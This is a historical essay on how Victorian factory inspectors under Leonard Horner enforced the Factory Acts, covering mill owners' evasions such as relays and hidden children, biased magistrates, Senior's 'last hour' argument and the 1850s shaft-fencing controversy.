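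In return, the UK Parliament gave the deputies, now called sub-inspectors, the same right of entry as the inspectors. Both could enter any part of a factory whenever anyone was employed there and, by day, any place they had reason to believe was a factory. They could question anyone who had worked in a factory in the previous two months, in private if they wished, and require a signed declaration. Hiding a child from them or knowingly delaying their entry now counted as obstruction. New occupiers had to send the London office the factory's location, type of work and source of power within a month of starting.

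The Act also gave inspectors a clear right to appoint certifying surgeons and cancel their appointments, although the Home Secretary could overrule them on appeal. Nobody with a financial interest in a factory could be a certifying surgeon. Parliament raised the fines and extended the time for bringing a complaint from fourteen days to two months. Two magistrates had to hear each case instead of one, and neither could be a factory occupier or an occupier's father, son or brother.

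Martin says that the inspectors sometimes asked to have their powers reduced. Hutchins and Harrison explain that acting as a magistrate had made the rest of their work awkward. An inspector relied heavily on persuasion, and an owner had little reason to speak frankly to a man who might use the conversation to convict him. An inspector who was accuser, witness and judge in the same case would also find it hard to answer a charge of bias. The inspectors had a more practical reason to give up their power to make rules. After 1837 they knew that the law officers could undo a regulation with a single opinion, but not a section of an Act.

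The Act can be read as replacing powers that were awkward for inspectors to use with ones they needed every day. Hutchins and Harrison say it strengthened the inspectors in several ways, and the staff figures support this. Before the Act, only the four inspectors had the right to enter a workroom. In 1845, nineteen officials had that right.

The case for the opposite reading is that, once an offence came to light, a conviction now depended entirely on local magistrates. In 1850 one bench refused to convict an owner who had not fenced his high shafts. Horner angrily demanded that the Home Secretary condemn the decision as illegal, without success, and Martin counts this among the occasions when Horner clearly regretted losing the power to judge. One-Place Studies, a local history site, quotes the historian Tupling's finding that magistrates in the Rossendale district in the middle of the century,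 "too often themselves owners", set penalties too small to stop evasion. Either the 1844 bar on owners hearing such cases was easy to evade, or Tupling was thinking partly of the years before it.

Losing the power to make rules also had a disadvantage. When owners used relay systems to get round the limits on hours, inspectors could not issue an order against the relays and had to wait for the Acts of 1850 and 1853. Still, an order strong enough to stop relays might well have ended the same way as Horner's rule on ages.

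The inspectors probably gained more than they lost. Their deputies had never been able to judge anyone, so they lost nothing in the exchange and could now see the children at work. The four inspectors could have heard only a small share of the cases anyway. They missed the power to judge cases most where the law was unclear, as it was on fencing machinery, because hostile magistrates could then decide what the law meant.

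| Power | Holder before 1844 | Holder after 1844 | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter workrooms | Inspectors only | Inspectors and sub-inspectors | Officials making most of the visits could at last see the work |
| Question people | Inspectors, on oath if they chose | Inspectors and sub-inspectors, in private if they chose | Workers could answer without a manager listening |
| Summon witnesses | Inspectors and magistrates | Inspectors could still summon them, but to appear before magistrates | Witnesses still depended on the accused for their jobs |
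| Make binding rules | Inspectors, subject to the law officers' opinion | Mostly Parliament | Rules were more secure but slower to change |
| Judge and fine | One inspector or one magistrate | Two magistrates | Convictions depended on the local bench |
| Require registers | Inspectors, by order | Parliament, by statute; inspectors and sub-inspectors could examine them | Deputies could check the records against the people in the room |
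| Choose surgeons | Nobody at first; inspectors by custom later | Inspectors, subject to appeal to the Home Secretary | The inspectors' own practice became law |
| Report to the Home Secretary | Inspectors | Inspectors | Reports supplied evidence and proposals for later Acts |

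## How did inspectors find out what happened inside the mills?

An inspector could walk into any working mill, but he saw only what was happening while he was there. To learn what happened at other times, he depended on registers that the mill occupier kept, certificates that surgeons signed and workers who could lose their jobs for talking. Owners, parents and workers found ways around all of these. Working hours became reasonably easy to check only in the 1850s, after Parliament set the times of day between which women and children had to do all their work.

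### Visits, and the news that travelled ahead of them

Horner warned the mill owners of Lancashire in 1836. According to Cawood, he published a detailed extract from the law in the London Gazette and the local newspapers, with model registers and time books, and sent every manufacturer a circular. His 596 inspections in his first five weeks still led to proceedings against about one owner for every five mills. Many of those owners probably hadn't expected an inspector to come.

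Mill owners who broke the law soon learned to prepare for inspections. In January 1839 Horner told the Home Secretary that his presence in a neighbourhood was "speedily known", and that lawbreakers then took "all means to escape detection". His report, reprinted in The Peel Web's *Inspectors of Factories*, lists Manchester and seventeen other places he had visited in the previous quarter. In a small town he might surprise the first mill, but the others had time to send children home or hide them.

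The same report describes a girl Horner noticed in a mill near Bury in November 1838, who looked too young for the twelve hours a day she was working. Her father, who employed her as his piecer, admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. She had been working those hours for more than two years. Horner thought she had probably been absent or hiding during earlier visits. He also believed that the mill owner, who had been described to him as a most benevolent man, knew nothing about it. So even an honest owner's assurance was weak evidence, because the adult workers who hired children had their own reasons to deceive him.

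### Registers and other paperwork

Registers were meant to account for the hours when no inspector was present. But the occupier or his clerk filled them in, and could hide overwork by writing down the legal hours. An inspector could check the names against the children in the room, but he could not tell whether a child recorded as leaving at four the day before had stayed until eight.

Some records were worthless even though nobody had forged them. Children under thirteen needed vouchers to show that they had been to school, but a voucher could be accurate about attendance and still be no proof that a child had been properly taught. Hutchins and Harrison tell how Horner once received a voucher that the teacher had signed with a mark instead of a name. When Horner asked him to read it aloud, he admitted that he couldn't. In another mill Horner found the school in the coal-hole, where the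 stoker heard lessons between feeding the engine fire.

Paperwork also took time from the inspectors' visits. In August 1838 the House of Commons ordered returns that included the number of workers and the source of power in every factory. Horner and his four superintendents spent a considerable part of the following months collecting and sorting the answers. One of his staff had done nothing else for more than a month, and Horner expected him to need nearly as long again to finish.

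The 1844 Act made the owners' records easier to check. Owners had to set their working hours by a public clock that the inspector approved, and hang up a notice giving the times for starting, finishing and meals. An inspector could compare the notice with what he saw in the room. The notice also gave the names and addresses of the inspector and sub-inspector, so workers could find out where to write. It included a summary of the Act as well. Horner wanted the summary in language that mill workers would understand at once, but Martin reports that the government's law officers refused in 1850.

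### Proving a child's age

Before 1844 an owner could work a thirteen-year-old for twelve hours but a twelve-year-old for no more than nine, so both the mill and the family could make money by overstating a child's age. A parliamentary committee heard in 1837–38 that children old enough to work the full day had become scarce, and that their wages had recently risen from 2s 2d to 4s 8d a week.

England had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so parents offered other proof of a child's age: baptismal certificates, some of them forged, and scraps from family Bibles, often visibly altered. The inspectors stopped accepting such papers and relied on surgeons' certificates, but dentists and cow-doctors signed some of those, and many qualified surgeons depended on mill owners and workers for their practice. A select committee gave three reasons for discounting the certificates: the ignorance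 of some practitioners, the dishonesty or negligence of others, and the "defective state of science itself".

Even when the surgeon was honest, a certificate could end up with the wrong child. In one common fraud, an older and stronger child went to the surgeon and a younger one used the certificate to get into the mill. Hutchins and Harrison say that one certificate might serve for a hundred children in this way. A boy in Glasgow visited one doctor after another and sold his certificates for a shilling or two. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* quotes an MP, J. S. Poulter, who told the Commons in 1836 that children dressed up to look older and that he could name eleven-year-olds with certificates giving their age as thirteen. To catch such swaps, the Manchester inspector had his surgeons keep duplicate certificates, visit the mills from time to time and compare the duplicates with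 the children at work.

Inspectors and surgeons also looked for a test of age that did not rely on anyone's word. Horner experimented with height and the state of the teeth. James Harrison, a doctor in Preston, wrote to him that "the truth is rarely told" and that he had settled on minimum heights of 4 feet 1 inch for a child of eleven, 4 feet 2 inches for twelve and 4 feet 3 inches for thirteen. These minimums rose by only an inch a year, while children of the same age can differ by several inches, so the rule would have turned away an undernourished thirteen-year-old and passed a tall boy of eleven. Still, a surgeon could apply it to everyone in the same way, and could point to it when a mill owner whose business he needed wanted a different answer.

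Birth registration was slow to help. The first children it covered did not turn nine until 1846 or thirteen until 1850, so for most of his career Horner had nothing better than a surgeon's judgement of a child's age. He had some reason to keep relying on that judgement in the 1850s, because a birth certificate proves when a child of a certain name was born but doesn't prove that the child in the mill is the same one.

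### Informants and the children at Earby

Workers knew a mill's real hours best, but a witness in a factory case often depended on the accused for a living. Martin reports that some magistrates, who were manufacturers themselves, ignored blatant intimidation of such witnesses. Owners could also obtain false testimony from workers. Petitioners who asked Parliament in the late 1840s to repeal the Ten Hours Act of 1847 later admitted, when questioned in person, that they had signed under threat of dismissal. Horner had 10,270 men questioned about the Act, and 70 per cent favoured a ten-hour day even if it lowered their wages.

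Horner made a point of meeting the Short-Time Committees on his tours, and encouraged his sub-inspectors to be equally open to them. In November 1844 the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, warned the inspectors that any communication with the committees would have "an injurious effect on the public service". His concern was reasonable, because the committees were campaigning to change the law and an inspector who took information from them gave mill owners grounds to call him partisan. But Horner continued to meet the committees, which could pass on a complaint without naming the worker who had made it. Few other channels offered that protection.

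Cawood credits workers' tips with many of Horner's most spectacular successes. The best documented is the case of Christopher Bracewell & Brothers, who had a mill at Earby, on the Yorkshire side of the county border. Horner and his sub-inspector, Jones, went there on 4 May 1849. The mill stood alone in an open field, and as they approached they saw one of the brothers running from the house to the mill. They were suspicious but found nothing wrong.

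An anonymous letter arrived the night after the visit, according to Cawood, or a few days later, according to Horner's report, which Spartacus Educational reproduces. It said Bracewell had seen the inspector coming and put the under-age children in the latrines. Jones returned with the superintendent of police from Colne, made his usual examination and then had the latrines searched. Thirteen illegally employed children were inside. Bringing a policeman from another town was sensible, given that Horner complained in 1858 of great difficulty finding a constable who was not under local influence.

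The letter worked because its writer never had to appear in court. The officials learned from it where to search, and they could then swear to what they found. But the letter also alleged that the children worked thirteen or fourteen hours a day, and the officials could not determine whether this was true by searching the building.

Inspectors also learned from rival manufacturers, but only about what those rivals could see. Horner told a select committee in 1840 that competition discouraged owners from running late at night but did nothing to stop the overwork of children, because "the lights in the window will discover the one but not the other". He thought the twelve-hour limit for young people over thirteen was probably obeyed in nine-tenths of mills, but that the shorter day for younger children was impossible to enforce satisfactorily. The same few officials enforced both limits with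 the same low fines, so the difference in visibility probably explains much of the difference in results.

### How the relay system defeated a visit

Relays began as a lawful way to staff a mill under the 1833 Act. Three children working eight hours each could do the work of two older ones working twelve. Horner said relays worked well wherever a mill used them regularly, but most mills that employed children under thirteen had no relay, and the people who ran them claimed to manage without the children for the last four hours.

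The law allowed a young person to work twelve hours a day, at any time between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Some owners abused this by moving people in and out throughout the fifteen hours. The inspector Howell described a system of "shuffling the hands about in endless variety" so that a complete set of workers was never in one room at the same time.

In 1844 Parliament tried to stop this by counting everyone's hours from when the first child or young person started work in the morning, and by making women and young people take their meals at the same time. But after the Ten Hours Act, some owners noticed that the law did not plainly say the hours had to be continuous. They could start everybody at six, send each person out for part of the day and keep the machines running well into the evening.

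By 1849, 114 mills in Horner's district worked this way. Most were open from six in the morning until half past seven in the evening, with ninety minutes for meals, so they ran for twelve hours. Each woman or young person could work only ten of those hours and had to spend the other two out of the mill. The timetable below is an invented example based on those hours. It follows a sixteen-year-old girl who should have two hours off late in the morning. Meals are from 8.00 to 8.30 and from 12.30 to 1.30.

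| Period | Owner's timetable | What she really does | Owner's explanation if an inspector finds her at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00–8.00 | Works | Works | Her time off comes later |
| 8.30–10.30 | Works | Works | Her time off comes later |
| 10.30–12.30 | Out of the mill | Works | Her time off is this afternoon |
| 1.30–3.30 | Works | Works | She was out this morning |
| 3.30–5.30 | Works | Works | She was out this morning |
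| 5.30–7.30 | Works | Works | She was out this morning |
| Total | 10 hours | 12 hours | |

The girl has worked two hours more than the law allowed, but every explanation is consistent with a lawful day. To rule them all out, an inspector would have to find her at work in all six periods of the same day. He would have to do the same for anyone else he suspected, while other workers came and went lawfully. If the owner divided her time off into half-hours, or moved it from day to day, six visits would not be enough. The girl could have told the inspector the truth, but she would have risked losing her job.

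Some mill managers and owners openly admitted that they could evade inspection. A manager in Manchester told Horner that if the law allowed relays, his firm could defy twenty inspectors. Hansard's *House of Commons*, the record of a debate in March 1850, includes Horner's report that an owner with more than a thousand workers told him he could cheat an inspector who was "actually living in the mill".

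Relays harmed workers even where owners kept to ten hours. Lord Ashley read the Commons a letter from a visitor to Stalybridge, near Manchester, who had found 335 women and young people working by relays in one factory. The managers sent them out in any weather, and some lived two miles away, so an hour or two off in the middle of the day was no use to them.

### From Grey's circular to a fixed working day

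The government's law officers agreed with the inspectors that relays were illegal, but many magistrates would not convict. After one bench dismissed the same case three times, Horner reported that every factory in that division could use relays and that he was powerless to prevent it. Law-abiding owners accused him of tolerating the practice and complained that they could not compete with mills that ran longer.

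The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, was under heavy pressure from employers' petitions and sent the inspectors a circular. It advised them not to prosecute owners for a breach of "the letter of the Act", or for using relays, unless the inspectors had reason to believe that young people were working more than the legal hours. Hutchins and Harrison date the circular to 5 August 1848, and Cawood dates it a year later. The earlier date is more likely, because Cawood also cites a minute of 10 August 1848 as evidence that the inspectors distrusted Grey.

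In his circular, Grey asked inspectors for evidence they could not get when a mill used relays. His advice still sounds moderate, since a girl who worked ten hours and went out for two had worked the hours Parliament intended. James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, thought his colleagues were being too literal. Horner replied to Grey that relays violated the law's "spirit and scope" and asked whether he was to stop interfering with the owners who used them. Grey answered that he did not intend to limit the inspectors' discretion, and the English inspectors went on prosecuting.

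Horner then took a test case, Ryder v Mills, to the Court of Exchequer, one of the highest courts in England, which ruled against him on 8 February 1850. Baron Parke said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays, but could not punish anyone without plain words in the statute. Parliament's intention was hardly in doubt, since Graham, whose government had passed the 1844 Act, had confirmed the inspectors' reading of it in 1845. The Spectator's *Frustration of the Factory Act*, published eight days after the ruling, blamed a local attorney for finding the flaw and magistrates for letting owners use it. Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (reproduced by Bibliomania) that many masters who had been afraid to use relays now adopted them.

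Ashley proposed to mend the Act with a single clause, but a conference of lawyers concluded that one clause would not work. The government instead proposed that women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 and 7, with an hour and a half for meals, and had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. Grey, who had asked inspectors to be lenient about relays, now told the Commons that he did not think anyone could enforce the limit on hours while the fifteen-hour range remained. Parliament passed the measure in 1850.

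Under the new rule, an inspector who found the sixteen-year-old at her machine at half past six in the evening, in a mill that had started at six that morning, had enough evidence for a case, regardless of when she had rested. But the Act did not cover children under thirteen, who could still work until 8.30 p.m. In 1850 the inspectors counted 257 mills in which 3,742 children stayed on to help the men after the women and young people had left. As long as that was legal, lights in a mill at eight o'clock were not proof of a violation. In 1853 Parliament gave children the same fixed hours. Men could rarely run the machines without helpers, so anyone who passed a mill working late now had reason to suspect it was breaking the law.

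Parliament made the limit enforceable by replacing a total that someone had to add up for each worker with a closing time that a stranger could check. But women and young people then worked two hours a week more than under the Ten Hours Act, and some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for agreeing to the change. The rule also banned honest relays along with false ones, and in practice it shortened the day for men, whom Parliament had never openly agreed to protect. Elliot, an opponent, complained about this in June 1850, according to Hansard's *Factories Bill*, and he was largely right about the effect.

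The Short-Time Committees wanted to go further and restrict the engine. A bill of 1853 would have stopped the power in every factory from 5.30 p.m. until 6 a.m. Inspectors would have found this even easier to check, because no machine could run while the engine driving it was stopped. The bill failed because it would have openly limited men's hours.

The fixed day still left room for small frauds. Some owners started a few minutes before six, finished about ten minutes late, and cut mealtimes slightly short at both ends. The inspectors called this "nibbling", and by Hutchins and Harrison's account it could gain an owner an extra month's work in a year. In 1859 Horner described how such owners posted a lookout, who signalled for the engine to stop and the workers to leave as soon as an inspector came in sight. The inspector had to prove that a named person was working, so a ten-minute fraud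 presented the same problem he had faced at Bury twenty years before.

### Accidents

Inspectors learned about accidents through mandatory reports. From 1844, a mill's occupier had to report to the certifying surgeon any injury that kept a worker away beyond nine o'clock the next morning. The surgeon investigated the cause and informed the inspector. An owner could hide a child for an hour much more easily than he could hide a serious injury from the surgeon and the neighbours. But the reports came too late to help the injured worker.

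The accidents that came to light showed that many owners were wrong about which shafts were dangerous. Overhead shafts carried power from the engine to the machines, and owners insisted that a shaft more than seven feet above the floor needed no fencing. They were thinking of people standing underneath, but shafts close to the ceiling caught workers who had climbed up to whitewash the walls or oil the couplings.

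The inspectors were partly responsible for this, because for nine years they had not fully enforced the duty to fence these shafts. Lord Palmerston, Home Secretary from 1853, told them that their own neglect had caused many of the accidents. In January 1854 they announced that they would require fencing on every shaft, however high.

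## How did mill owners resist in the courts, in Parliament and in the press?

Some mill owners evaded the law by hiding children or running relays. Owners with money and standing could also fight it openly. Some judged factory cases themselves, others pressed ministers to loosen the Act, and in 1855 a group formed an association that tried to have Horner dismissed. They failed, but in 1856 they persuaded Parliament to weaken the machinery safety law he was trying to enforce.

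### Mill owners on the bench

Between 1833 and 1844 a magistrate who owned a mill could lawfully try factory cases. Horner described some of these cases in a letter of May 1837, which the economist Nassau Senior printed in *Letters on the Factory Act*. One owner had heard a case alone against his sons, who were the tenants of his mill. Another had judged his brother. When these magistrates convicted, they always gave the lowest penalty they could, sometimes for a second or third offence.

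Horner wanted Parliament to bring back the ban on magistrates with ties to mills hearing factory cases. He thought many of them were biased without knowing it, and that people would suspect the motives of even an honest one who showed leniency. Senior objected that nearly every merchant or manufacturer in the factory districts had some connection with a mill. He argued that a ban would leave the cases to clergy and country gentlemen, who generally disliked the mill owners' politics and had no practical knowledge of factories.

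Senior was right that impartial magistrates could be hard to find. *Judicial impartiality and the use of criminal law against labour* (Godfrey, 1999) examines the Yorkshire courts that tried workers for taking wool home from the mill. In Bradford and neighbouring East Morley, 80 per cent of the magistrates owned mills. Manufacturers made up less than 5 per cent of the Lancashire county bench at mid-century, but a county average is a poor guide to the magistrates in a cotton town. Godfrey also quotes an 1872 newspaper report about another law, which barred magistrates with an interest in the trade from hearing a labour dispute. At Leigh this disqualified every magistrate in the division, and the prosecution had to withdraw.

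### The Ashworths in court

Henry Ashworth and his brother Edmund ran cotton mills near Bolton and had a good name as employers. In May 1837 Edmund told Senior that the Act had so many rules that a superintendent could get any manufacturer convicted. He admitted that he knew of no one convicted over a mere formality. About a week later the superintendent John Heathcote inspected the Ashworths' mill and charged the firm.

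Senior also printed a letter from Edmund, who said ten of the charges concerned only four children. None of the four had a surgeon's certificate of age. The firm's clerks did not enter children in any of the mill's books until the surgeon had certified them, so each missing certificate led to other offences. Edmund said the surgeon, whom the inspector had appointed, lived two and a half miles away and had agreed to call every few weeks to certify all the newcomers. One of the four children had worked for two and a half days.

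The case came to court in Bolton on 12 June. Cawood reports that factory owners sat alongside the four magistrates, who let them make a public statement after the verdict. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds and convicted the firm on three more. They imposed the minimum fine, 60 shillings in all, with 51 shillings in costs.

The total of £5 11s was small compared with the nearly £200 a year that Edmund said the firm spent complying with the Act. Horner probably cared more about the publicity. He told Senior that for many owners, appearing in court was the most serious punishment.

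Cawood finds it astonishing how much the magistrates favoured the owners, and the seating arrangements are evidence for his view. But if Edmund was telling the truth about the surgeon, a neutral court might also have been lenient. Even so, the firm was not blameless. Edmund had told Senior that it let children work without their school certificates because the machinery would otherwise stand idle.

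Horner prosecuted the Ashworths again in May 1840, for illegally working a child under thirteen. He produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that Horner had proved his case but acquitted the firm because the offence had not been wilful or grossly negligent. They fined the child's father 20 shillings and costs instead. Cawood calls the grounds for acquittal spurious, but Section 31 of the 1833 Act allowed them, and fathers did sometimes deceive mill owners about a child's age. Other magistrates were stricter. In 1843 those at Bury fined a firm in Heywood 20 shillings, saying that owners were responsible for what their overlookers did.

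In 1840 a select committee of the House of Commons examined how the Act was working. It publicly rebuked the Lancashire magistrates and called for a clause to bar mill owners from judging factory cases, which Parliament enacted in 1844. The magistrates remained unreliable, and in 1849 Horner complained that they had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions.

### A bill with one clause

Owners also tried to change the 1833 Act. In March 1836, its last stage was bringing twelve-year-olds under the shorter working day. That month Charles Poulett Thomson, President of the Board of Trade, introduced a bill to repeal one section of the Act and let these children go on working twelve hours.

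Manufacturers had pressed for the bill, but three of the four inspectors had recommended the same thing in 1835. The Times objected that Thomson would leave "the children free to perish, if it suits their fancy".

In May the Commons gave the bill a second reading by a majority of two. Some newspapers and magazines alleged that mill owners had bribed members to vote for it, though Cawood cites no proof. Hansard records that on 10 June Thomson told the House he had dropped the bill because he could carry it only against the wishes of a very large number of members, and that the responsibility lay with the Commons. The owners' narrow failure increased the inspectors' influence, because the Home Secretary, Lord John Russell, then began asking them for advice on changes to the law.

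### Senior's last hour

The owners were more afraid of a ten-hour day. Senior, who taught political economy at Oxford, toured the Manchester district in the spring of 1837 and sent Thomson his findings. He wrote that a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous", because a cotton mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of work.

Senior imagined a mill that cost £80,000 to build and equip. Its owner had another £20,000 for cotton, coal and wages, which he spent and recovered about five times a year. He sold £115,000 of goods a year. The law then allowed an average working day of eleven and a half hours, or 23 half-hours, so each half-hour brought in £5,000 over the year. Senior reckoned that the first twenty half-hours replaced the £100,000 the owner had laid out, and the next one paid for the wear and ageing of the machinery. The last two produced all of the £10,000 net profit, so he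 concluded that shortening the day by an hour would wipe it out.

*Senior's 'last hour'* (DeLong, 2018) calls this an analytical blunder. Senior treated the £100,000 as a cost that stayed the same however long the mill ran, but a mill that stops an hour earlier uses less cotton and coal. The table repeats his calculation on the assumption that spending on materials and wages falls in proportion to output.

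| Yearly figures | 11½-hour day | 10½-hour day, by Senior's method | 10½-hour day, with costs falling too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £105,000 | £105,000 |
| Materials and wages | £100,000 | £100,000 | £91,300 |
| Wear of machinery | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | Nothing | £8,700 |

Profit falls by about 13 per cent. It would fall further if the owner kept paying a full day's wages, but he would still make some profit because he would spend less on materials.

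Senior had a better argument, which did not depend on this sum. Mill owners had put most of their money into machines, which earned nothing while idle. One of the Ashworths told him that a labourer who put down his spade idled eighteen pence of capital, while a mill worker who went home idled a hundred pounds' worth. The leading fine spinners estimated that a ten-hour day would raise their prices by 16 per cent. Senior feared that foreign customers, who bought three-quarters of Britain's output, would turn to cheaper rivals.

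Horner, the inspector for the main cotton district, concentrated on the profit figure in his 1837 reply. He doubted that owners made only 10 per cent, because so many of them had started without a shilling, borrowed all their capital and quickly grown rich. He warned Senior that people in trade always tried "to show for how little they work". But he did not notice the flaw in the calculation, and he accepted the owners' most important economic claim, that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences". According to Martin, he had changed his mind by the early 1840s, and he later vigorously supported the Ten Hours Act.

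The Spectator repeated the argument in June 1837, within days of its publication. Karl Marx later accused the Manchester manufacturers, in *Capital*, of having taught it to Senior. The charge is at least half right, since Senior acknowledged that his profit figures came from manufacturers, and he had no independent way to check them.

### What the owners said they wanted

All but two of the owners Senior met said they accepted the limit on children's hours, but they complained about how it was enforced. A court could fine a master for overworking a child who had lingered for a minute to keep out of the snow. It could convict him of keeping false records if one child in eighty came and went half an hour late. The owners said the inspectors issued detailed rules and then changed them before anyone had understood them. They also suspected adult workers of keeping children late to get their masters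 fined and make the Act unbearable.

Mill owners objected even more strongly to letting superintendents walk through the workrooms. A large mill depended on strict discipline, and the owners asked how a regiment could keep order if an official invited the privates to report their officers. Senior met one manufacturer who was preparing to move to the Tyrol if Parliament let the superintendents in. Others said they would keep them out by force, which Senior thought an idle threat.

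Horner challenged the owners to name one prosecution for the trivial offences they described. He said that the children in his cases had stayed late to clean machinery while the adults were at dinner, and that the false registers showed eight hours' work for children who had done twelve. He refused to excuse paperwork breaches, because he could judge whether an owner had obeyed the law only from the records. He pointed out that distillers and soap-makers put up with similar bookkeeping for the sake of the excise duties.

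But Horner did suggest a compromise in which an inspector could offer the owner a small fine for a minor breach, and the owner could either pay it or have the case heard in court. That would have met much of the complaint about public disgrace. He also did not object to letting the government approve the inspectors' rules in advance.

The owners were still on fairly good terms with Horner. They told Senior that Horner had done a very difficult job "mildly and judiciously". By 1855 he was trying to make them fence their overhead shafts, and that year a meeting of manufacturers accused him of a "vindictive spirit".

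### The shafts

The inspectors decided in January 1854 to enforce the fencing of high shafts. A month earlier, the engineer William Fairbairn had given the owners expert support by reporting that fencing horizontal shafts was neither practicable nor safe. The inspectors answered that mills in most districts already used safeguards and that Lancashire was the exception. Their answer appears in Charles Dickens's weekly magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online.

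In March 1854 the Home Office relaxed the requirement to fence horizontal shafts and suggested other precautions, which few owners adopted. It withdrew the concession on 8 January 1855. Dickens Journals Online shows that inspectors were now to prosecute owners who had not fenced their shafts, without waiting for an injury. Owners had some reason to feel badly treated, because official policy had changed three times in about twelve months after years of lax enforcement.

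Owners predicted ruinous expense and warned that casing the shafts would cause fires. *Household Words* replied that a factory in Paisley had cased 324 feet of shafting for £16 4s, or a shilling a foot. In 1854 the magazine had reported that a large firm paid a £10 fine and a guinea in costs after its machinery killed a woman. At the Paisley price, that sum would have bought 221 feet of casing. The 1854 article remarked that killing a neighbour's horse through negligence would have cost the firm £40 to £60. Both articles are on Dickens Journals Online.

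These figures show that mill owners could afford to fence at least an ordinary length of shaft. They do not address Fairbairn's objection that fencing might be unsafe, which only experience in working mills could settle. The inspectors' best evidence was that mills elsewhere had already fenced their shafts and kept operating.

The two sides also argued about the number of accidents. *Fencing with Humanity*, an April 1855 article on Dickens Journals Online, cited the inspectors' latest half-yearly report, which recorded more than 2,000 accidents and 21 deaths from machinery. The chairman of an owners' meeting compared the accidents with the roughly 600,000 people working in inspected factories. Over a full year, those figures would mean that about one worker in 150 had a reported accident and about one in 14,000 died.

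The owners were right that any one worker's risk of death was low, but that was a poor reason to leave a known danger in place when spending a shilling a foot might remove it. They also had a fair complaint about language. *Household Words* admitted that it had often written "unfenced shafts" when it meant every kind of resistance to the fencing law, so its readers could not tell how many accidents the high shafts had caused.

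### Dickens, Martineau and the association

Henry Morley wrote most of the attacks on the mill owners in *Household Words*, including five articles between April and September 1855. Dickens, as editor, was responsible for them. Harriet Martineau, a journalist well known for her popular books on political economy, defended the owners. She had written for the magazine too, and Fielding and Smith's *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* (1970) says Dickens had been glad to recruit her when he founded it.

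Martineau first offered her article to the Westminster Review. Its editor, John Chapman, largely shared her dislike of state interference but refused to print personal attacks on Horner and Dickens. In letters summarised in the Martineau Society's *Continued Journalism; Last Arrangements (1855)* (2023), he called Horner "an honest man anxious to fulfil his idea of his duty". Chapman pointed out that some factory owners did break the law, and asked her to present the case for legislation too. She complained that he lacked the moral courage to publish her.

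The owners' association published Martineau's piece instead, under the title *The factory controversy*. She argued that the inspectors could not apply the law correctly, because they confused a mill's gearing with its machinery, and that their supporters had exaggerated the injuries. She thought government measures to protect the workers were impractical and did more harm than good. She also predicted that either the textile industry or the existing factory law would have to go, because the two "cannot longer co-exist" (quoted on Dickens Journals Online).

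Martineau's technical objection deserved an answer, because the meaning of the fencing clause was still in dispute. Her prediction that fencing would destroy the industry was much weaker. The industry had operated under a fencing law since 1844, and nobody had shown that shaft casings could ruin it. Her choice of publisher also hurt her case. In January 1856, *Household Words* replied in "Our Wicked Mis-statements" (Dickens Journals Online) that she had called for dispassionate and disinterested critics of the law, then let the most interested party of all distribute her pamphlet. Morley wrote the article, and Dickens edited it carefully and added passages of his own.

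The association had begun as the Factory Law Amendment Association, with Henry Ashworth as president. At its first meeting, in March 1855, members called Horner's prosecutions "highly disgraceful" and hoped that Horner, who was 70 and in their words "a very old man", would soon retire. The association later became the National Association of Factory Occupiers, and the Martineau Society names Robert Hyde Greg as its president.

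In 1837 Horner had told Senior that Parliament would probably never have interfered if every mill had been run like those of the Ashworths and the Gregs. Members of both families now led the campaign against him. They had never accepted his view that good employers must put up with some inconvenience so that the law could control bad ones. Their reputations made them more useful to the campaign than an owner known for overworking children would have been.

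In November 1855 the association petitioned Sir George Grey, again Home Secretary, to remove Horner. Grey refused. But in 1856 Parliament gave the owners much of what they wanted on fencing. The new Act required them to fence only those parts of the gearing that women, young people and children were likely to touch, and sent disputes about the rest to arbitration. A man who climbed up to oil a coupling near the ceiling therefore lost the automatic protection that the inspectors had claimed for him.

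### Why Horner kept his post

Cawood says it is unclear exactly why Grey and Lord Palmerston, by then Prime Minister, rejected the petition. Their decision was not inevitable, since hostile engineers and doctors had forced Edwin Chadwick, the sanitary reformer, off the General Board of Health in 1854.

Palmerston's experience of Horner probably helped. As Home Secretary, Palmerston had found Horner prompt and thorough, and had asked him to draft the 1853 Act. He read Horner's letters closely enough to have his secretary ask for larger handwriting. Grey had also taken Horner's advice on a law for cotton printworks. Neither minister could easily have found another official who knew the textile mills as well. Cawood suspects that Horner might have been less lucky if Russell had still been Prime Minister, so the protection depended partly on who held office.

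Publicity also made dismissing an inspector politically riskier. Anyone could obtain the inspectors' half-yearly reports, and almost every newspaper covered them. MPs who wanted stronger laws quoted them in debates. The Times printed long extracts with approval and kept calling for full enforcement into the 1850s. Much of the northern press took the owners' side, and the Manchester Guardian encouraged them to demand Horner's removal. But ministers worked in London, where he had more support in the press, and they would have had to explain why they were dismissing a man whose findings newspaper readers knew.

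Few mill workers could vote, so they had little direct power to protect an inspector. But they supplied tips that led to some of his best-known prosecutions, and their open support made it harder for owners to claim that he was harming the people he was supposed to protect.

Cawood concludes that Grey's refusal established the important principle that a civil servant could not lose his job because of outside lobbying. One case is weak evidence for that, especially so soon after Chadwick's fall. The owners had also found that they did not need to remove the inspector if they could change the law he enforced.

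The government did not give Horner its full support either. Grey reprimanded him for provoking the owners and told him to moderate the comments in his reports. The letters Cawood cites date from June 1855, so the reprimand came before the petition. Home Secretaries and their officials also repeatedly scolded him for passing information to newspapers.

The Home Office could also change what the public read. Martin cites minutes from January 1848 and December 1851 on its demands that Horner revise his reports. In 1849 Horner told his daughter, "I will in my reports tell the facts", whether or not they reflected badly on the government. In 1856 he refused to revise his report on the fencing cases and insisted on publicly answering the charge that he was partial and malicious. An inspector without his reputation or private income would have found it much harder to do either.

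The London and Westminster Review had proposed a remedy in October 1836, which was to remove the inspectors from the Home Office and have them report directly to Parliament. Ministers could not then have altered their reports, but an inspector in Horner's position would have depended on the House of Commons for protection. The Commons had voted for Thomson's bill in May 1836 and would pass the fencing Act of 1856.

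## How well did enforcement work?

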